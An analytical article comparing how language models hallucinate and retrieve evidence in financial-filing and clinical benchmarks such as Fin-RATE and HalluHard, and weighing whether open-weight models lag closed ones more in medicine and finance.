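*Fin-RATE* tests both abilities with 7,500 questions about 43 companies, based on 2,472 filings with the US securities regulator. Each of its three tasks has 2,500 questions:

- **Single passage.** The model interprets or calculates something from one passage.
- **Company comparison.** The model compares companies' filings for the same year. One question asks how Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, and Veracyte, which sells diagnostic tests, described the impact of COVID-19 in 2020. Eagle Materials warned of possible harm, while Veracyte reported harm that had already happened.
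- **Change over time.** The model follows one company through several years of filings, for example to explain how the hotel-software maker Agilysys changed its products.

In the main experiment, 17 models received exactly the passages they needed. Three judge models then labelled each answer correct (accurate and complete), partial (sound but missing key information), incorrect (containing factual errors or contradictions) or a failure (empty or off-topic). The table gives the average share of correct answers.

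| Group | Single passage | Company comparison | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (3 models) | 39.7% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| Open-weight, general-purpose (10) | 27.4% | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| Finance-specialised (4) | 23.9% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |

The closed models' lead over the specialised ones doubled from about 16 percentage points on single passages to about 32 on comparisons. Yet the best model on single passages was a specialised one, Fin-R1, which got 57.5% right, followed by gpt-oss-20b with 43.5%. On comparisons, Fin-R1 got only 3.3% right.

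In one of the paper's failure cases, a model was asked how the geographic breakdown of a company's revenue had changed. The correct percentages were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. The model found both but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise. It also listed several trends that contradicted one another. Both percentages appear in the filings, so a program that only checked whether each number was in the source would have passed the answer.

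Models can make the same kind of error in comparisons. In another case, a model credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improved liquidity, when Cadiz's own cash position had worsened. The model also mixed 2021 figures into an analysis of 2020.

Models also lose points for errors other than false statements like these. On questions about change over time, the judges attributed 35.4% of the errors to misunderstanding the question, such as summarising each year separately instead of describing the trend, and 8.4% to false trends.

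### Whether financial training explains the collapse

*Fin-RATE* attributes the specialised models' collapse to fine-tuning on single documents, which could encourage pattern-based guessing. But the scores don't isolate that cause.

The tasks differ in length as well as in kind. The average input is 802 words for a single passage and 43,674 for a comparison, about 54 times as long. Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of task type by lengthening the text while keeping the question the same, as PHANTOM does.

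General-purpose models did much worse on comparisons than on single passages too. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 34.9% to 4.3%, and gpt-oss-20b from 43.5% to 2.4%. The specialised models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two of them look no more fragile than general-purpose models of about the same size.

| Model | Type | Single passage | Company comparison | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
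| Fin-R1, 7B | finance-specialised | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | general-purpose | 12.8% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Fino1-14B | finance-specialised | 30.7% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | general-purpose | 26.4% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

Fin-R1 and Fino1 are older than Qwen3, so the Qwen3 models are not their base models. Fin-R1 beat Qwen3-8B on every task, while Fino1 answered 41 of the 2,500 comparison questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 42. The other two specialised models, FinanceConnect and Touchstone-GPT, lower the group's average. Touchstone-GPT answered nine of the 2,500 single-passage questions correctly, perhaps because its fine-tuning included many short tasks such as classifying headlines.

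The closed group is also too narrow to represent closed models in general, since it consists only of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 with web search and GPT-5 with web search. GPT-4.1 fell from 38.6% to 28.9% on comparisons, while GPT-5 stayed at about 43%, so much of the group's small average drop comes from GPT-4.1.

Many of the open-weight models' bad results were empty or off-topic answers rather than hallucinations. Qwen3-14B gave such answers to 1,361 of the 2,500 comparisons, whereas a version of Qwen3-30B designed for much longer inputs did so only nine times. The average comparison is roughly 58,000 tokens long, well above the limit of about 33,000 that Qwen3-14B has in its standard configuration. Input limits probably don't explain all of these failures, because the much larger DeepSeek-V3 gave 1,517 such answers.

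*Fin-RATE*'s closest measure to a hallucination rate is the share of answers labelled incorrect, which shows a different pattern from the share of correct answers.

| Group | Incorrect, single passage | Incorrect, comparison | Failures, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 15.3% | 31.2% | 0.6% |
| Open-weight, general-purpose | 23.1% | 38.2% | 24.5% |
| Finance-specialised | 40.5% | 39.0% | 37.0% |

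By this measure, the specialised models hardly changed while the closed models' rate doubled, so the gap between them shrank from 25 to 8 points. However, a model that returns nothing can't state anything false, and if these failures are left out of the denominator, the gap grows slightly, from 26 points (41% for specialised models against 15% for closed ones) to 31 (62% against 31%). The closed models' lead in complete, correct answers did double, but this doesn't mean that specialised training doubled the excess of false answers.

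The choice of judges may also have helped the closed group a little. GPT-5's verdict had 20% of the weight on single passages but 74% on comparisons, where GPT-5 itself finished far ahead. The researchers chose the weights to match human verdicts, and the combined judges agreed with people about 90% of the time, so any bias is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap.

### How a retrieval system works

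The models discussed so far had the right passages. In practice, an analyst types a question and a retrieval system has to find the passages needed to answer it, usually in five steps.

1. **Splitting.** The system cuts the documents into passages. *Fin-RATE*'s filings make 15,311.
2. **Indexing.** For a keyword search, the system records which words each passage contains. For a search by meaning, a small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings.
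3. **Searching.** A keyword method such as BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and rare words count for more. A search by meaning converts the question into a vector too and compares it with each passage.
4. **Reranking.** A slower model may read the best candidates alongside the question and put them in a new order.
5. **Answering.** The language model receives the question and the top few passages, and writes an answer.

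The usual measure of how well two vectors match is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|),

where *q* is the vector for the question and *d* the vector for the passage. The closer the result is to 1, the better the match.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a passage is useful. Last year's risk disclosures may match a question almost as well as this year's, since companies reuse much of the wording. In *Fin-RATE*, on questions about change over time, BM25 found passages from the right year in 94.3% of cases, compared with 74.7% for search by meaning. BM25 can match "2022" exactly, while the vectors used in search by meaning represent such details less precisely. On questions comparing companies, search by meaning did better, finding evidence on several companies in 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for BM25, presumably because companies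 describe similar things in different words.

Combining the two methods often gave worse results than using either one alone. Their lists of top passages overlapped by only 1% to 6%, so the combined ranking mixed one method's good results with the other's bad ones.

### Where retrieval breaks in financial filings

For 75% of the company comparisons, *Fin-RATE*'s searches returned none of the needed evidence. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the searches didn't cover every company, so the model had to compare one company's filing with little or nothing from the other.

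The researchers then gave four models the top five passages for 500 questions from each task. No combination of model and search method reached 27% accuracy. The table gives each model's best result. (GPT-5 had web search in the tests with the right passages.)

| Task | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, retrieval | Fin-R1, right passages | Fin-R1, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 43.0% | 26.2% | 57.5% | 10.8% |
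| Company comparison | 43.6% | 10.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Change over time | 43.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% | 3.0% |

Fin-R1's lead on single passages disappeared when it had to rely on a search. *Fin-RATE* puts the drop in accuracy down to the search and not to the models, but a short calculation suggests that Fin-R1 had a problem of its own. If *r* is the share of questions for which the search finds the needed passage, then

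accuracy = *r* × (accuracy with the passage) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy without it).

The best search method for Fin-R1 retrieved the designated passage for about 35% of questions (*r*). If the model had answered those questions as well as it did when given only that passage, it would have scored at least 0.35 × 57.5%, or 20%. It scored 10.8%, so the four other passages in the prompt must have made it miss about half of the questions it should have got right. GPT-5 scored 26.2% with *r* at 33%, and the designated passages account for about 14 points of that score. It must therefore have answered roughly 18% of the remaining questions correctly without the designated passage, perhaps from another passage that repeated the fact or from memory.

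*Fin-RATE* gives no credit for abstention, even when a search returns nothing useful, so these scores only partly reflect how often the system hallucinates.

Another approach, called GraphRAG, answers questions from summaries of a document's contents instead of searching its raw text. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen tried it after an earlier study there had traced two thirds of models' errors on annual reports to retrieval. A language model first extracts the facts in a report, such as figures, business areas and legal entities, and the relationships between them. An algorithm divides the resulting network into thematic groups, and the language model summarizes each group at several levels of detail. This should help with questions about totals across several business segments, where no single passage has the answer.

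With Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points but the hallucination rate rose by 6.1, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025). Siegfried Handschuh, one of the researchers, suggests that the group summaries sometimes confuse the model. The summaries are also generated text, so an error in one can reach the user even if the model makes no mistake in the final step. If a correct answer scores 1 and each hallucination loses *w*, the net change is 2.1 − 6.1*w* points, which is negative once *w* exceeds about a third.

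In the earlier study, the same model's answers were 91.6% correct and 3.2% hallucinated. Adding the two changes to these results would give 93.7% and 9.3%, which total 103%. Either the second study had a different baseline, or an answer could be correct on the main point and still contain an invented detail.

### Retrieval from clinical guidelines

Retrieval has worked much better in medicine when the system searches a small set of documents that contains the answer. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions based on the German guideline for mouth cancer. Each model answered with and without retrieval from that guideline, with nothing else changed. The search combined keywords and meaning, then reranked the candidates, and its top five passages had a recall of 92%. According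 to an automatic judge, retrieval reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4%.

With retrieval, hallucinations fell in all five models. Accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models but only slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, which were already good. Retrieval therefore appears to help a hospital more if it runs a modest open-weight model.

The researchers relied on the automatic judge because they couldn't keep their human experts blind. Even with the citations removed, the experts identified with 98.5% accuracy which answers came from a model with access to the guideline. The judge wasn't told which answers these were, but its scores closely tracked the experts', so they may reflect some of the same preferences. The reference answers also came from the guideline that the system searched, so the test is close to a best case for retrieval.

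*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) reports similar success with guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. On 70 questions, o4-mini's faithfulness was 0.995 with retrieval and 0.348 without. Faithfulness scores normally measure whether the supplied passages support an answer, not whether it is true, so the lower figure doesn't imply a hallucination rate of 65%.

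Retrieval is less successful when the search covers a large part of medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts evaluate each stage of a typical system on 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled those on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the system searched research abstracts, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks, and gave 16 passages to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

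1. **Finding.** Only 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none were. Together, the 16 passages supported a third of the statements that a correct answer had to include.
2. **Selecting.** The models often relied on the wrong passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question.
3. **Answering.** The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, a difference of 12 answers out of 200.

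Llama, the smaller model, was more sensitive to irrelevant passages than GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Llama also added references that weren't among the retrieved passages. The researchers could not verify 77% of these, so a reference list does not prove that a system retrieved the sources it cites.

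The following results use whole answers as the unit, although the definitions of an error differ.

| Study | What the system searched | Answers with an error, no retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | one guideline | 42% | 4% |
| *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* | answers to common patient questions | 38% | 10% |
| Kim, Sohn and colleagues, GPT-4o | broad medical literature | 32% | 38% |
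| Kim, Sohn and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | broad medical literature | 60.5% | 61.5% |

The second row comes from *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, in which patients asked ChatGPT questions before consenting to a procedure. With retrieval, five of 52 answers contained a hallucination. In four of those five, the documents had no information on the question, and the model made up the missing information, much as the models in FinTrust did when the researchers had deleted the figures.

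Better searching and filtering can partly fix these problems. Kim, Sohn and colleagues trained a small model to discard irrelevant passages and used the language model's first answer as a new search query. On harder exam questions, the two changes together raised accuracy by up to 12 points for Llama and 6.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with the same models without retrieval. GPT-4o gained nothing on the easier exams, where it already scored about 86% to 93%. Commercial products such as OpenEvidence also search a large literature, so the quality of their searching and filtering probably matters a great deal.

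Long conversations can also undo the benefit of retrieval. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, put the same question to a clinical retrieval system 100 times. It hallucinated in 5% of answers at the start of a conversation and in 40% after ten earlier exchanges. They tested only one question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Most benchmarks start a new conversation for every question, so they would miss this problem.

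### Checking an answer against the guideline afterwards

A system can also use retrieval to check an answer that the model wrote from memory. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested such a system on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini split them into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1 mini had rejected, for up to three rounds. The test covered four search methods and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

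The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected in the first round and found that 284 were hallucinations. Another 235 were consistent with the guideline, and most of the rest agreed with another source or a different version of the guideline. Counting every rejected claim as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number.

These false alarms did harm because the system then "corrected" statements that were already right. The corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained among the rejected claims in the final answers.

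Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors in claims that the checker was still rejecting. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims found five wrong, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong. If each were in a different answer, they would affect 24% of the answers. The estimate ranges from 95 to 963 wrong claims, and even 95 could affect up to 5% of the answers.

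A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations the researchers eventually confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The whole experiment cost about $52, so a clinic could easily afford the extra runs, but each one also adds false alarms.

### Searching a patient's record

Patient records are harder to search than guidelines. They can contain thousands of notes, many with text copied from earlier ones, and similar wording does not reliably indicate relevance. *MedBeads* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory result that makes a drug unsafe for a patient but shares no words with the prescription. Conversely, a diagnosis that doctors later withdrew still perfectly matches a search for the disease.

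*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tests how well nine models answer questions from patients' records. A language model generated questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to hospital, and physicians checked them. The final set has 508 questions, drawn from the records of 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. The main score, fact recall, is the share of the reference answer's facts that the model's answer includes.

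Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 0.78, when the researchers filled its input with the patient's most recent notes. Even then, it left out more than a fifth of the expected facts. Hallucinations were rare. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers.

Some omissions could mislead a doctor as badly as a false statement. When asked about the history of pancreatitis in a patient with stomach pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed episodes from December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two admissions later in 2022 with normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. Such an answer can point to the wrong diagnosis even if every statement in it is true.

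As in *Fin-RATE*, combining sources was harder than reading one. On questions that needed evidence from several encounters, recall was 0.12 lower when the models read recent notes in a long input, 0.13 lower when they searched by meaning, and 0.20 lower when the model ran its own keyword searches in several steps. Searching by meaning matched the recall of the long input with 69% fewer tokens, and it could reach old notes that no longer fitted into the input.

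The open-weight models didn't collapse on these long records. Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion parameters, had a recall of about 0.74, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task and scoring differ from *Fin-RATE*'s, but the result suggests that the open-weight models' failures on long filings had more to do with that generation of models than with their being open-weight.

The recall figures are probably too low, because doctors can reasonably disagree about what an answer should include. When Cahoon and colleagues scored a subset against several valid reference answers and kept the best match, recall rose by 0.12 on average, but omissions remained common.

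A system can also retrieve other patients' records as examples, which can directly cause hallucination. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5, an older image-reading model, reports on other X-rays to help it write reports on 100 chest X-rays. Reports on similar cases doubled its score for identifying the right findings, from 0.201 to 0.402, while reports on clinically different cases cut it to 0.043. The model was largely copying the retrieved reports. With similar cases, 95% of its reports contained at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that were absent from the correct one.

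A doctor can catch copied findings by comparing the report with the image, and can check a claim about a patient's history by following a link to the original note, but omitted information has no link to follow. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, argue that omissions will therefore become a bigger problem than hallucinations, especially since search methods improve more slowly than language models. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a study by Roberts raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered missing information until the interviewer asked. Nobody has yet measured how often such omissions harm patients, partly because finding them requires reading the whole record, which these systems are meant to spare doctors from doing.

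## Is the gap between closed and open-weight models larger in these fields?

Closed models did better than open-weight ones in several of the medical and financial tests described so far. Lu and colleagues found hallucination rates from 29.1% for the closed Claude Sonnet 4 to 59.0% for the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Closed models averaged 62.6% on Pan and colleagues' difficult prompts, and open-weight ones averaged 72.5%. In *Fin-RATE*, the closed models' lead more than doubled when the questions compared companies. These results show a gap in medicine and finance, but they don't show that it is larger than in other fields, because none of the tests included everyday questions for the same models.

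### What a wider gap would look like

The claim concerns a difference between two differences:

widening = (open-weight rate − closed rate, in medicine) − (open-weight rate − closed rate, on everyday questions).

All four rates must come from the same models under the same scoring rules. Comparing a medical benchmark with a general one does not meet this condition, and the gap between closed and open-weight models on general tasks varies a great deal with the choice of models.

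*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on general knowledge. Each question asks for a short overview of a random Wikidata entry and three particular facts about it, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the response with the entry's description to see whether the model has written about the right thing. If it has, further checks look for the three facts. The main score is accuracy adjusted for question difficulty, and an abstention earns one point out of three.

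| Group | Adjusted accuracy | Responses about the wrong thing | Facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (10 models) | 55.9% | 13.3% | 29.4% |
| Open-weight, 235 billion parameters or more (7) | 48.3% | 22.2% | 34.5% |
| Open-weight, 8 to 32 billion (5) | 24.1% | 54.8% | 51.5% |

(The third column leaves out abstentions, and the fourth covers only responses about the right thing.)

The closed models lead the large open-weight ones by about 8 points and the small ones by about 32. Pan and colleagues found a 10-point gap in medicine, so the gap would seem to grow slightly there if compared with the figure for large models, or shrink to a third if compared with the figure for small ones. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents in browsers, office software and code, found a gap of about 6 points. Six closed models hallucinated in 33% of situations on average,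 and the five open-weight models that completed the test did so in 39%.

AA-Omniscience tests the same models in several subjects, but Jackson and colleagues published domain scores that were scaled separately, so we can't tell from them how large any gap is.

### The same models in four subjects

HalluHard comes closest to a proper test, and its published table gives a separate hallucination rate for each model in each subject. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 250 opening questions each for law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 for coding, and experts in each field reviewed them. For the medical questions, GPT-5-mini turned guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from NICE, into exam-style questions. One asks about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment. Half the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other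 half papers with 5 to 30.

In each test conversation, the model answers three questions: an opening question and two follow-ups, which another model writes while playing the user. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each subject except coding and checked five random claims per response. That made at most 1,500 claims (100 × 3 × 5) per model in each of those subjects.

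The judging program checks a claim against its cited source by running up to five rounds of web searches and keeping the most relevant text, about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then judges the claim. If the result is inconclusive, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web searches.

Under these rules, a claim counts as a hallucination if the source supports it only in part, or if it is true but has a wrong citation. The judge once rejected a citation of a real physics article because the model gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. A rate of 85% therefore means that the model usually couldn't name, from memory, a source that fully backs what it wrote, not that 85% of the medical statements are false.

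A human reviewer checked 100 of the judge model's decisions in law and agreed with 94% of those about whether the source exists and 86% of those about what it says. Fan and colleagues report no such check for medicine. Mistakes that affect all models equally would make the gap harder to detect but would not create one. However, a judge model from OpenAI could conceivably favour OpenAI's models.

The table compares the strongest model from each of three closed developers with three open-weight models that reason at length before answering. None of the models had web search.

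| Model | Type | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | closed | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | open-weight | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 74.6% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | open-weight | 95.0% | 93.5% | 70.0% | 61.8% |
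| GLM-4.7-thinking | open-weight | 90.9% | 90.7% | 67.7% | 59.2% |
| **Closed average** | | 81.8% | 81.1% | 41.4% | 29.9% |
| **Open-weight average** | | 91.3% | 90.9% | 64.5% | 65.2% |

By this measure, the open-weight models are worse in all four subjects, but the gap is smallest in medicine, at 9.5 points, compared with 9.8 in research, 23.0 in law and 35.3 in coding.

### Why the ratio gives a different answer

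The same table can support the opposite conclusion, that medicine has one of the largest gaps, if the gap is measured as a ratio. In medicine, sources supported 18.2% of the closed models' claims and 8.7% of the open-weight models' claims, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio is also 2.1 in research, but 1.65 in law.

The reversal comes from a ceiling effect. No model can hallucinate on more than 100% of its claims, so when the closed models are at 81.8%, the open-weight ones can be at most 18.2 points worse. The actual difference is about half of that maximum. In law, the maximum is 58.6 points, and the actual difference of 23 is less than half of it. Near the ceiling, a gap looks small in points but large as a ratio of the few claims that are not hallucinated.

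The odds offer a compromise, because they have no ceiling:

odds = hallucination rate / (1 − hallucination rate).

In medicine the odds are 0.818/0.182 ≈ 4.5 for the closed models and 0.913/0.087 ≈ 10.5 for the open-weight ones, a ratio of 2.3.

| Measure of the gap | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in hallucination rates, points | 9.5 | 9.8 | 23.0 | 35.3 |
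| Ratio of hallucination rates | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Ratio of supported shares | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of odds | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

An odds ratio of 2.3 would raise a hallucination rate of 5% to about 11%, 30% to about 50%, and 82% to about 91%. The same odds ratio can therefore produce a gap of about 6, 20 or 9 percentage points, depending on how hard the questions are. Measured by odds ratio, open-weight models are about as far behind closed models in medicine as in research and law.

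The coding results need more careful interpretation because the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains one invented package, function or installation command. Suppose each response has ten independent chances for such an error. Error rates of 3.5% and 10% per chance would then produce hallucinations in 30% and 65% of responses, almost exactly the averages in the table. The 35-point gap in coding could therefore come from a 6.5-point gap in the error rate per chance.

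The medical ratio also depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.2-thinking. Without it, the closed average rises to 85.8%, the difference falls to 5.6 points and the ratio of supported claims falls from 2.1 to 1.6. None of HalluHard's four subjects is everyday knowledge, so the benchmark can compare medicine only with other specialist subjects. Among those subjects, its results are not good evidence that open-weight models fall furthest behind in medicine.

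### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to test whether the subject affects hallucination. They wrote 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. The geography, history and science questions are about invented or extremely obscure things, such as the official elevation of the nonexistent "Mount Everbriar".

In art and research, half of the 200 questions concern real but little-known items, such as a painting shown by a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and half concern invented works. The wording is otherwise the same, so a question about the size of a real painting is matched by one about the size of an invented painting.

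The models were more likely to make up details about the obscure real works than about the invented ones, on which they abstained more often. An obscure real painting appears a few times in the training text, which may be enough for the model to recognise the title but not to recall the dimensions. Fan and colleagues write that "hallucinatory behavior does not seem to be domain-dependent".

This supports the view that the rarity of a fact matters more than its field. If so, the gap between closed and open-weight models should widen on obscure questions in any subject, and it would be wider in medicine only to the extent that medical questions concern rarer facts. But the five subjects tested did not include medicine or finance, and each set had only 50 questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between fields.

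### What web search does to the comparison

Fan and colleagues gave two of the closed models web search.

| Model | Medical guidelines | Research | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% → 29.2% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0% → 48.8% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 33.5% → 35.6% | 32.2% → 15.8% |

Search helped most where the models had done worst, and in medicine it cut Claude's hallucination rate by about two thirds. It was better at preventing invented references than at making claims match their sources. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims on these questions weren't supported by their source. Fan and colleagues note that GPT more often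 cites research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude more often cites encyclopedic pages. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier for models to read.

The open-weight models had no search in this test because the services Fan and colleagues used to run them didn't offer it. If the best available version of each product is compared, most of the gap in medicine comes from the missing search tool, which a hospital can add to a model on its own servers. The two closed models with search were at 39.0% in medicine, and the three open-weight models without it were at 91.3%. That gap of 52 points, compared with 30 in law, could be mistaken for a special weakness of open-weight models in medicine.

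### Finance, with the same passages for every model

No published test compares the same models on financial and everyday questions. The best recent evidence on the size of the gap between closed and open-weight models in finance comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which describes the Financial Touchstone benchmark. The benchmark has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from companies around the world. Each report gets the same six questions, on its key figures, cash flows, revenue, revenue growth, business segments and legal form.

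A search program finds five passages for each question and gives the same ones to all 20 models, so differences between the models can't come from better search. A Claude model then compares each answer with a reference answer written by a person.

The passages were sufficient for 2,392 questions, and the main results cover only those. The table shows models for which Spörer's text gives both figures.

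| Model | Type | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Mistral 3 | open-weight | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | closed | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| Grok 4 | closed | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 69.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, at 88.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was second, at 86.7%. Kimi K2.6 came third, followed by two other open-weight models, GLM 5 and Mistral 3. Kimi also hallucinated less than GPT-5.2 (2.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (1.7%). People answering the same kind of questions were 82.8% accurate, with a hallucination rate of 2.8%.

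Spörer describes the hallucination rate as a share of claims, but the lowest rates match a count of answers, since 0.08% is two answers in 2,392 and 0.13% is three. Kimi and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore practically level. The rates are also low because the definition of hallucination is narrow. If a model takes a figure from the wrong year or the wrong row of a table, the judge records an error, whereas FAITH counts every wrong figure as a hallucination.

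A change of judge makes Kimi's hallucination result less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the first 16 models, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 graded the four that Spörer tested last: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 5.1. Those four rank second to fifth for low hallucination. Spörer had other judges regrade 100 answers, found 89% to 94% agreement, and concluded that the change of judge doesn't explain the grades. But Kimi and GPT-5.2 differ by about two answers in a hundred, and a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a judge effect of that size. The change of judge is less likely to explain Kimi's high accuracy, because the gaps in accuracy are much larger.

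On some questions, models that usually score lower did better. For example, Tata Consultancy Services reports its revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. GLM 5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max gave the right figure for 2022, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Spörer suggests that Chinese models may have seen more Asian financial documents in training. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, so a benchmark with many Asian reports could show a smaller gap than one built on American filings, such as *Fin-RATE*.

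Search quality affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Averaged over all 20 models, accuracy was 77.9% when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't, a difference of 66 points, while the best and worst models were only 19 points apart. Retrieval accounted for 48.9% of all failures, so a bank with a poor search system would probably gain more by improving it than by replacing an open-weight model with a closed one.

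### Other explanations for a gap

Size explains a good part of many gaps, because small models have less room to store rare facts. The effect is large in *KGHaluBench*, which also includes gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis, as quoted by Willison (2025), called this the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, a common type of AI chip. It scored 40.6%, about 15 points below the closed average and twice the gap for the large open-weight models.

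Hospitals may therefore see a wider gap than benchmarks of the largest models suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would need

3 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.5 trillion bytes,

or 1,500 gigabytes, just to hold its parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so that means at least 19 chips. If hospitals run models that fit on one or two chips while everyone else uses the largest ones through online services, then the open-weight models in hospitals really will be further behind, but because of their size and not because medicine is harder for them.

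Release dates matter too, because models improve quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

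These lags measure general ability, not hallucination, but HalluHard suggests that hallucination rates can also improve within a few months. GPT-5-thinking, from August 2025, hallucinated on 83.8% of medical claims, and GPT-5.2-thinking, from December, on 74.0%. That 9.8-point drop is slightly larger than the gap between the closed and open-weight averages. Newer models aren't always better, though, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5-thinking and did slightly worse. Age can't explain the gap between closed and open-weight models in HalluHard, because all six models in that comparison date from November or December 2025.

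These models are old, and the gap may have changed since. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. That score is little evidence of how often it hallucinates, since a model's general ability is a poor guide to how readily it abstains.

The lag can also depend on whether the test is public. According to *How far behind are open models?*, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. This may be because some developers tune their models to public tests, or because the questions leak into the training data. A hospital that tests models on its own private questions may therefore find a larger gap than public medical benchmarks suggest. Spörer kept the financial questions off the web before releasing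 them and found no clear sign of leakage, but couldn't rule it out for the four models tested last.

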